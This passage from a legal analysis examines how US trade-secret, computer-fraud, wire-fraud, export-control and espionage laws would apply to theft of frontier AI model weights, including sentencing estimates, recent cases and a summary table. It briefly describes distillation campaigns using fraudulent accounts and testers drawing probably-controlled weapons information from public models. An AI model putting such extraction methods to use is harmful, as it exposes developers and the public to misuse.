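In an intermediate case, an engineer's account can open the folder, but a company rule forbids her to open it. *Van Buren* left open whether only technical barriers limit access or whether written rules do too. Prosecutors would argue that a rule closing the folder to her limits access, unlike a rule about what she may do with its contents. The defense would argue that an employer should not be able to create federal crimes by changing its written policies. A developer can avoid the dispute by making the system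 enforce the rule, for instance by requiring a second person to approve any copying of the weights, so that an engineer who fakes the approval has bypassed a technical barrier.

### Wire fraud and stolen property

The Congressional Research Service notes that people charged with stealing trade secrets can often also be charged with computer fraud, wire fraud or moving stolen property.

Wire fraud, under section 1343 of Title 18, is a scheme to get money or property by deception using interstate or international communications, such as email. It carries up to twenty years in prison, twice the maximum for one count of trade-secret theft. In *Carpenter v. United States* (1987), a newspaper reporter secretly passed the contents of upcoming columns to stock traders while pretending to keep his employer's confidences. The Supreme Court held that the newspaper's confidential business information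 was property, and that depriving the newspaper of exclusive use of that information was enough for fraud, even without a financial loss.

An engineer who promises to protect the weights and secretly sells them does much the same. Hackers who log in with stolen passwords also deceive the company. An engineer who publishes the weights destroys the developer's exclusive use more thoroughly than the reporter did. But *Carpenter* compared the reporter's conduct to embezzlement, which it described as taking entrusted property "to one's own use", and the engineer could argue that she didn't take the weights for her own use. She could also say that she deceived nobody if she had permission to open the file and immediately announced what she had done. Lying to a supervisor about why she needed a copy would weaken that argument.

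Prosecutors have won a wire-fraud conviction against an insider accused of helping a foreign state. Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, gave Saudi officials information about users. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo* lists guilty verdicts for acting as a foreign agent and for one count of wire fraud, but acquittals on five other wire-fraud counts. Because the case involved user data, it does not settle how a jury would treat stolen model weights.

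The National Stolen Property Act, section 2314 of Title 18, is less useful. It covers moving stolen "goods, wares, merchandise, securities or money" worth at least $5,000 across state or national borders. The Second Circuit held in Aleynikov's case that code he had uploaded was not goods, and weights sent over the internet are just as intangible. An engineer who walks out with the company's own drive has taken a physical object, and prosecutors would argue that the weights on it count toward its value. If she copies the weights onto a drive she bought herself, the defense can argue that she moved no stolen goods. Prosecutors rarely need this law when they have a trade-secret charge.

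### The loss from a model that cost $2 billion

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, reportedly cost more than $2 billion to develop, according to the law firm Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*. Suppose an engineer with no criminal record steals weights that cost $2 billion, takes them to a startup and is convicted of one count under section 1832. The table uses the loss thresholds that took effect in November 2026 and assumes that no other adjustments apply.

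| What the judge counts | Loss | Levels added to 6 | Total level | Range in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual loss, after the FBI recovers the only copy | $0 | 0 | 6 | 0–6 |
| Profits that the startup meant to take from the developer | $40 million | 22 | 28 | 78–97 |
| Development cost | $2 billion | 30 | 36 | 188–235 |

The $40 million is an assumption, and the startup's business plan would be the best evidence for such a figure. The development cost is easier to document, but lawyers can still argue over what to include. Beck Reed Riden puts the marginal cost of training compute for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, at about $6 million, which excludes costs such as salaries and earlier research. A loss of $6 million would add 18 offense levels and give a sentencing range of 51 to 63 months.

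Prosecutors would argue that the startup saved the full $2 billion. The defense would argue that the developer still had its model, that customers kept paying for it, and that a newer one would soon have replaced it anyway. Lost profits seem the fairer measure when the file never reached anyone who could use it. If the weights are published, the developer permanently loses control of the model and its actual loss could be very large, but the person who published them is the hardest to convict under section 1832.

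The ten-year maximum would cap the sentence on a single count at 120 months, well below the guideline range for a $2 billion loss. Prosecutors could add separate counts for copying, sending and possessing the weights. They could also charge wire fraud, whose guideline starts one level higher. The range would then be 210 to 262 months, though the legal maximum for one count is 240.

A startup that knowingly received the weights could face a much larger fine, because the fine for an organization can be three times the secret's value to it. If the weights saved the startup $2 billion, the fine could be $6 billion.

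### Secrets taken from AI developers in 2025 and 2026

Several companies and prosecutors have brought cases over secrets taken from AI developers, but none of the cases described here is known to involve a frontier model's weights. Ding, for example, took documents about computing infrastructure.

The closest case is a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers. xAI alleged that Li sold about $7 million of its shares, quit three days later, and admitted in writing that he had taken secrets about its Grok model, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reported that his lawyer accepted that the judge would issue a temporary restraining order but worried that complying with parts of it could incriminate him.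 Li allegedly stole xAI's "entire code base". Source code shows how a company trains and runs a model, but someone with the code but not the weights still has to pay to train the model.

Li has denied wrongdoing, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). In Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit*, Tishler, a trade-secret lawyer, described the choice he faced. Answering xAI's questions could help the FBI's criminal investigation, but if he stayed silent, xAI could ask the civil court to hold that against him.

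xAI separately sued OpenAI, which had been recruiting Li. Judge Rita Lin dismissed one version of the complaint in February 2026, writing that merely possessing trade secrets is not misappropriation, Courthouse News reported. In June she dismissed the case for good. She found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI pushed Li to reveal anything confidential, since employers routinely ask candidates about their past work.

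Criminal law is stricter about possession. A startup that knowingly keeps stolen weights can violate section 1832 even if it never runs the model, provided it has the required intent. Prosecutors would therefore not have to prove that a stolen file or method shaped something inside a rival's model, a difficulty that Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* raises. Use might also be easier to prove with weights, because investigators could compare the stolen weights with the rival's.

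In October 2026, prosecutors accused Abdulrahman Alfozan, a former OpenAI engineer, of hiding a recorder behind a television in a room used by executives. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* reported that he allegedly wanted to record confidential talk about the company's technology. He pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording private conversations, which carries up to five years in prison, and his trial is due to begin on January 20, 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). Prosecutors said he had been in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, but they have not charged him with espionage. OpenAI said it had found no proof that he took source code or customer data. The recording charge helps prosecutors because they do not have to show that anyone in the room discussed a trade secret.

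Other disputes concern hardware or other business secrets. OpenAI alleged that a former employee sent more than 100 files about an unreleased device to personal accounts and pitched it to Apple (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI says ex-employee took device files before returning to Apple*). Apple had sued OpenAI and several former employees that July over alleged theft of intellectual property (Deutscher, 2026, *Apple sues OpenAI, former employees over alleged intellectual property theft*).

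There has been no case about weights, possibly because developers guard them better than documents, victims keep quiet, or thieves have gone unnoticed.

### Copying a model by querying it

A competitor can also imitate a model without taking its weights. In a method called distillation, the competitor sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The new model may behave similarly, but it has different weights, and the competitor still has to pay for training. According to Sokhansanj, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese AI companies had generated more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

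In September, US agencies accused Chinese AI firms of "industrial-scale" theft of trade secrets, according to Egypt Independent's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* (2026). Sokhansanj had argued in July that trade-secret law fits distillation poorly, because any customer can see a model's answers. The EEA's definitions partly support him, because they don't treat reverse engineering as an improper way to acquire a secret. But improper means do include misrepresentation, which covers opening accounts under false names. The lawyer Michael Ng says that existing laws can help developers and that "technical feasibility alone does not make distillation lawful", according to Kobre & Kim's *Michael Ng featured in IAM Magazine on AI Distillation* (2026).

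The main difficulty for prosecutors is that an answer available to every paying customer is not a secret, even if someone uses a false name to get it. They would have a better case if the account holders extracted something the developer hides from customers, such as a model's full reasoning. Courts had not explicitly decided the question by June 2026, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*.

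Computer fraud is a more promising charge, though breaking a website's terms of service is generally not enough after *Van Buren*. If a developer blocks a company and the company returns through fake accounts, prosecutors can argue that the company got around a real barrier. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy group, thinks that campaigns using thousands of fake accounts probably violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), but that American prosecutors often cannot enforce the law against people in China.

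## Whether export-control and espionage law reach stolen model weights

From January 2025 until November 2026, US export regulations listed the weights of the most advanced unpublished AI models as controlled technology. The Commerce Department never enforced the listing and has now removed it. Someone who steals a frontier model's weights today and sends them abroad therefore breaks the export laws only in particular circumstances. The Espionage Act probably does not cover the theft unless the developer made the stolen version for the government.

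### The listing of unpublished weights

In its last week, the Biden administration added model weights to the Commerce Department's control list under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The entry, numbered 4E091, was part of a larger rule on AI chips known as the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, it covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would need about 116 days to perform that many. Commerce would presume against granting a license.

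The rule made an exception for companies based in a short list of friendly countries, provided they stored the weights securely. The text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) required them to keep the weights on dedicated devices, vet their staff and limit how fast data could leave through any interface. If an interface was fast enough to leak the whole model within six months, users could reach it only through a narrow, well-defined connection. For a one-terabyte model, that threshold is about 63 kilobytes a second, far slower than an ordinary home internet connection. These storage rules might have prevented more thefts than the threat of prison, because they would have made copying slow and easy to notice.

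Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days earlier, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, but the formal rescission took another 18 months. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the EAR, sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). In May, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026).

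The rescission finally came in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule mainly about chips that took effect on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rule removed entry 4E091.

The delay could matter for an old theft, because courts apply the export rules in force on the day of the export. Suppose an engineer emailed a frontier model's weights to a foreign firm in December 2025. The listing was still in the regulations, so prosecutors could argue that she needed a license. But Commerce had announced that it would not enforce the requirement, and she could say she took this to mean the export was legal. Prosecutors would have great trouble proving that she acted willfully.

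### An order about two models

On June 12, 2026, while it was ignoring its own listing, Commerce instead used an "is informed" letter to Anthropic to control two models. Such a letter immediately imposes a license requirement on the company that receives it. This one required a license before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality on short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

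The government was reportedly worried that users could get around the safeguards and use the models to find and exploit unknown software flaws. On June 26, Commerce exempted some trusted organizations from the requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Commerce withdrew the controls altogether in a letter dated June 30.

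Most of the legal criticism concerned access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argued that people who send a prompt and receive an answer never see the model's weights or code, so the developer has probably not released technology to them. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter on June 23, a week before Commerce withdrew it.

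These objections do not help a thief, because she takes the weights themselves. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein called weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls.

But a letter of this kind is a poor basis for prosecuting an employee. Commerce addressed it to Anthropic, so an engineer who sent the weights abroad that month could argue that nobody had informed her of any requirement. Even if she had read about it in the news, she could challenge the letter's scope. Commerce cited two provisions. One concerns military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia, while the letter covered foreigners from every country. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies.

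### Licenses that a thief might still need

With the listing gone, prosecutors would first have to show that weights are technology or software under the EAR. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use another item. Mayer Brown noted that the June letter did not identify any item for which the Anthropic models were required. Prosecutors could argue that a developer's software cannot run the model without the weights, so they are information required to use it. The defense could reply that the weights are the product itself, not information about how to use a product.

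Prosecutors could instead call the weights software. That would work if the engineer emailed the weights abroad, but it would create a problem if she handed them to a foreigner in California. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the "deemed export" rule covers technology and source code but excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people cannot easily read. Weights resemble object code in that respect, so she could argue that there was no export until the foreigner left the country with the file.

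An export-control charge also depends on whether the export needed a license. Items without their own entry on the Commerce list can go to most countries without one. An engineer who takes a general-purpose model's weights to a startup in London would probably not need a license, even though she stole them. A model adapted for hacking might need one, because the list already covers some software specially designed to produce or control hacking tools.

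Other requirements depend on who will receive the item and what they will do with it. Exporters need a license to send almost anything subject to the EAR to a heavily embargoed country such as North Korea, and to send many items to companies on the Entity List. They also need one if they know the item is for developing weapons of mass destruction, or for a military-intelligence organization in a country named in the rules.

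The military-intelligence rule is the most promising for prosecuting an engineer who gives weights to foreign spies. Prosecutors would have to prove that she knew whom she was dealing with and knew that sending the file was illegal. They might also have to prove which agency the spies worked for, because the rule defines a military-intelligence user as an intelligence organization of the armed forces. China's Ministry of State Security, which employed the convicted officer Xu Yanjun, is a civilian agency. An engineer who dealt with it could argue that the rule did not apply, unless prosecutors could show she knew the file was also meant for the military.

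Hackers who copy model weights from a server in Virginia can be exporters themselves, which is why Su Bin's guilty plea covered illegal exports as well as hacking. But whether they needed a license would still depend on the destination, recipient or use.

The November 2026 rule could make stolen weights less useful abroad even though it no longer lists them. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to data centers that provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. A Chinese company with a stolen frontier model might therefore have more trouble renting enough computing power to serve many customers, though it could still run the model on chips it already had.

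### Why published weights are different

The EAR exclude published technology and software, with some exceptions for encryption software. Information counts as published if anyone can get it and pass it on without restriction. Entry 4E091 accordingly left out open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the weights. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* gives two general reasons for excluding public information from export controls: controlling it would be futile and would restrict legitimate research and debate.

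In a Federal Register passage quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*, BIS judged that the benefits of letting developers publish weights without a license "currently outweigh the risks". The word "currently" allowed for a different judgment about a more dangerous model. But by then a control on the weights might come too late because, as Joe Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

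An engineer who posts stolen weights online could claim the exclusion for published information. Prosecutors would answer that the weights were still secret when she uploaded them, so the upload was an export of unpublished technology. That seems right, since otherwise anyone could avoid the export rules by posting controlled technology publicly. But prosecutors would still need to identify a license requirement, and they probably could not, because the control list has no entry for weights and she had no particular foreign recipient in mind.

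### Models built or adapted for weapons

The Arms Export Control Act (AECA) covers some models more clearly. Suppose the company that makes the missile seeker trains a small model to recognize ships in the seeker's images. The missile needs this model to find its target, and the State Department's rules cover software directly related to a listed weapon. The weights could also be technical data, because a factory would need them to make a working seeker. An engineer who emailed them abroad without a license, knowing this was illegal, would commit the same crime as if she had emailed the drawing.

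A general model can become subject to these rules through further training. If the missile company trained a frontier model on its restricted test results to help design seekers, the adapted weights might contain technical data. Prosecutors could have an expert put the same design questions to the original and adapted models. If only the adapted model produced the company's unpublished answers, the jury would have good evidence that its weights contained controlled information.

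A general-purpose model ordinarily falls outside the Munitions List because its developer did not design it for a weapon. Under the State Department's rules, a buyer's intended use does not by itself make an item a defense article. A model that an army uses to plan deliveries or write code is in this respect like the ordinary trucks and laptops that military customers buy.

Prosecutors could try to get around this by arguing that a general-purpose model's weights contain technical data if anyone can extract such data from the model. According to Just Security, the Law Reform Institute worked with an expert on the Munitions List to test public models from four leading American developers. The testers asked straightforward questions without trying to defeat safeguards, and every model produced information that was probably controlled in at least one weapons category. They did not build anything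 to check whether the information was accurate.

This argument is too broad. If a frontier model's weights were technical data, the developer would need a license to let a foreign employee work with them or to store an ordinary copy abroad, and no developer has operated that way. The information also does not exist in readable form until someone prompts the model for it, and some of what the model produces may already be public. A theft charge based on this argument would imply that every leading developer had been handling arms data, and a theft case would be an odd place for the government to first take that position.

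### What the government may classify

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, limits classification to information that the US government owns or controls, or that is produced by or for it. "Control" here means the originating agency's authority to regulate access to the information, so an agency does not control a company's files merely because it regulates the company.

A developer that trains a model with its own money and staff owns the resulting weights. Officials cannot mark those weights Secret solely because they believe the theft would badly damage national security, and buying a subscription to the model does not give them that power.

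The position is different if a developer adapts the model for classified work. Suppose a developer working as a cleared contractor trains its model further on Secret intelligence reports for an agency. The agency can classify the new weights because they are information produced for the government and a user might be able to get the model to repeat the reports. The contractor then has to protect the weights as it would the reports. An engineer who willfully takes them home can face charges under section 793, and one who delivers them to a foreign intelligence service can face charges under section 794. The AECA would also apply if she sent them abroad, since the Munitions List includes classified items that are not listed elsewhere.

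Installing an ordinary model on a classified network does not have the same effect. The agency may treat the drive as classified because of the other material on it, but the weights are identical to the copy on the developer's commercial servers. Someone who copies them from those servers has not taken a government secret.

The legal protection for test results depends on who produced them. If government scientists test whether a private model can help someone make a nerve agent, the agency can classify their report. It cannot classify the developer's own report on the same question unless the developer did the work for the government or used classified information. An engineer who stole both reports could face an espionage charge for the first and a trade-secret charge for the second, even if both reports reached the same conclusion.

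### Whether private weights could be a defense secret anyway

Because national defense information need not be classified, prosecutors could try to charge espionage over weights that the government had no power to classify. They would start with the broad definition of national defense in *Gorin*, which includes activities of national preparedness.

A model that can find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them has obvious military uses. The June letter shows that the government has already treated two such models as a national security concern. The text of Section 794 also does not require the government to own the information. An engineer who gives the weights to a foreign intelligence service clearly has reason to believe that they will help a foreign nation.

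The main obstacle is the rule, developed from *Heine*, that the government must hold the information closely. A developer may guard its weights with armed security officers, but those officers work for the developer and protect its business. Prosecutors could point out that for 18 days in June 2026 the government decided who could use Mythos 5 and Fable 5. But that was a brief restriction on distribution, and the government did not possess the weights or run the system that protected them. Prosecutors would have a better argument if officials had to approve every person and company that held a copy.

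Fair notice is another problem. The Court in *Gorin* rejected a vagueness argument because of the state of mind the Act requires, which the spy has. But markings and security training also tell a cleared engineer which documents are defense secrets, and an engineer at a private AI company may have neither. Commerce also removed frontier weights from its export list in November 2026, so it would be odd for the Justice Department to tell a jury that an engineer should have recognized them as a defense secret.

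The engineer who publishes the weights can also argue that the First Amendment protects the publication. In a case about encryption, the Sixth Circuit held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights are less clearly speech, since a computer produces them and people cannot read them. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Ben Vagle, October 2026) describes the question as unsettled. Even if weights are speech, the First Amendment does not give an employee the right to steal them. It would offer more protection to a researcher who had no part in the theft and later discussed or shared the published file.

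Together, these objections make an espionage conviction for stealing ordinary private weights unlikely. The close-holding requirement is the government's biggest obstacle, because it applies even when an engineer sells the weights to a hostile intelligence service.

### Private ideas that the law does restrict

Congress has used separate laws to restrict some secrets that private people create. Under the Atomic Energy Act, data about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons are "Restricted Data" no matter who produced them, unless the government has released them from that category. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because no official has to classify it first. Someone who passes it on intending to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage can go to prison for life.

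In 1979 the government sued to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article by Howard Morland, a journalist with no security clearance who had used public sources and interviews to work out how a hydrogen bomb functions. A federal judge in Wisconsin temporarily blocked the article. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information, so no appeals court decided whether the government could suppress an idea that a private citizen had put together himself.

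A model trained on secret bomb designs would contain Restricted Data, and stealing it could be a crime under the Atomic Energy Act. A general-purpose model mostly repeats physics that the government released long ago. Prosecutors might still argue that a very capable model had worked out secret design details by itself, as Morland had tried to do. If they were right, the developer would also be storing nuclear secrets on commercial servers, and the government would probably try to secure or change the model long before it considered prosecuting a thief.

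Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office can order an inventor to keep an invention secret if an agency such as the Defense Department believes that publishing the patent application would harm national security. This applies even if the government had no part in creating the invention. An order normally lasts up to a year, but the office can renew it. The inventor can ask for compensation, and someone who knows of the order and willfully discloses the invention faces up to two years in prison.

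This law could apply to a new training method that a developer tried to patent. It is unlikely to protect the weights, which a developer would normally keep as a trade secret rather than try to patent.

Both laws give people better warning than an espionage charge over private weights would, because the Atomic Energy Act names the subject it covers and a secrecy order names the invention. They also suggest that Congress says so when it wants to control privately created information. Prosecutors could correctly answer that the same conduct may violate several laws, but an espionage charge would still require the government to have held the information closely.

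### Proposals to control or protect weights

The simplest change would be to put weights back on the Commerce list. A thief who willfully sent listed weights abroad without a license would then commit an export crime, and prosecutors would not have to show that the recipient was a spy. They could use the developer's records to prove how much computing the training had taken.

A computing threshold is a rough measure of danger, because developers may later produce equally capable models with less computing, and a fixed threshold would miss them. A listing would also affect honest employees, because showing the weights to a foreign colleague could require a license. Rozenshtein warned that such a control could exclude the researchers needed to fix a dangerous model and make it hard for American developers to recruit abroad. A Lawfare article objected more broadly to the idea that the United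 States can stay ahead by denying its best models to rivals.

Mayer Brown suggested that Commerce could use a temporary category, 0Y521, for models with particular technical features. This would be quicker than designing a permanent control, and Commerce could change it as models improved. Unlike a private letter to one company, a published entry would bind thieves and give them notice that they need a license. But Commerce would have to decide which abilities are dangerous and how to measure them, which is harder than counting operations.

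In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Supporters can argue that a foreign military benefits about as much from using a powerful model over the internet as from running its own copy. Critics can reply that the power could extend to many ordinary cloud services. The bill would do little about stolen weights, since sending them abroad is already an export if the EAR cover them. It might help against someone who kept a stolen model on an American server and let a foreign agency use it from abroad.

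An executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary way for developers and the government to work together on releasing frontier models. Cooperation can begin without years of rulemaking, and officials may learn about a dangerous model before the public can use it. But a developer can refuse to take part, and the cooperation does not by itself make the theft of weights a crime.

Rozenshtein wanted Congress to create a framework with clear standards and procedures if the government is going to treat frontier models as national security assets. Shortly before the June letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably dangerous, but with safeguards against political favoritism. Favoritism is a real danger because a company denied a license could earn nothing from a model that cost billions.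 Vagle recommended building First Amendment protections into any licensing system, whether or not weights count as speech.

A narrow public listing would be the most useful of these changes for prosecuting thieves. It would create the missing license requirement without stretching the Espionage Act, and employees would know in advance what they may not send abroad. It would not help much if the engineer took the weights to an American rival, but she could already be charged with theft of trade secrets.

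### The four thefts under each statute

The table assumes the theft happened after November 19, 2026, and that the developer had trained a general-purpose model privately and kept its weights secret. It also assumes that the rival startup is American, that the engineers had permission to open the file, and that the hackers copied it from a server in the United States. The words after each colon name the missing or doubtful element.

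If the engineers or hackers instead took a version the government had classified, a charge under section 793 would be likely in all four cases. Charges under section 794 and the AECA would also be likely against the engineer who gave it to foreign intelligence and against the hackers, though American authorities might never arrest them.

| Statute | Engineer to American rival | Engineer to foreign intelligence | Foreign state hackers | Engineer publishes online |
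|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) | Likely | Likely if paid; otherwise unlikely: intended economic benefit | Arguable: intended economic benefit | Unlikely: intended economic benefit |
| Economic espionage (section 1831) | Unlikely: foreign government benefit | Likely | Likely | Arguable: knowledge that a foreign government would benefit |
| Computer fraud (section 1030) | Unlikely: unauthorized access | Unlikely: unauthorized access | Likely | Unlikely: unauthorized access |
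| Wire fraud (section 1343) | Likely | Likely | Likely | Arguable: deception to obtain property |
| Stolen property (section 2314) | Unlikely: physical goods | Unlikely: physical goods | Unlikely: physical goods | Unlikely: physical goods |
| Acting as a foreign agent (section 951) | Unlikely: foreign government direction | Likely if officials directed her; otherwise unlikely: direction or control | Unlikely: acting inside the United States | Unlikely: foreign government direction |
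| Export in breach of the EAR | Unlikely: export | Arguable: license requirement | Arguable: license requirement | Unlikely: license requirement |
| Arms export under the AECA | Unlikely: export and Munitions List item | Unlikely: Munitions List item | Unlikely: Munitions List item | Unlikely: Munitions List item |
| Gathering, passing on or keeping defense information (section 793) | Unlikely: close holding by the government | Unlikely: close holding by the government | Unlikely: close holding by the government | Unlikely: close holding by the government |
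| Delivering defense information abroad (section 794) | Unlikely: foreign recipient and close holding | Unlikely: close holding by the government | Unlikely: close holding by the government | Unlikely: close holding by the government |
| Atomic Energy Act | Unlikely: Restricted Data | Unlikely: Restricted Data | Unlikely: Restricted Data | Unlikely: Restricted Data |
| Invention Secrecy Act | Unlikely: secrecy order | Unlikely: secrecy order | Unlikely: secrecy order | Unlikely: secrecy order |
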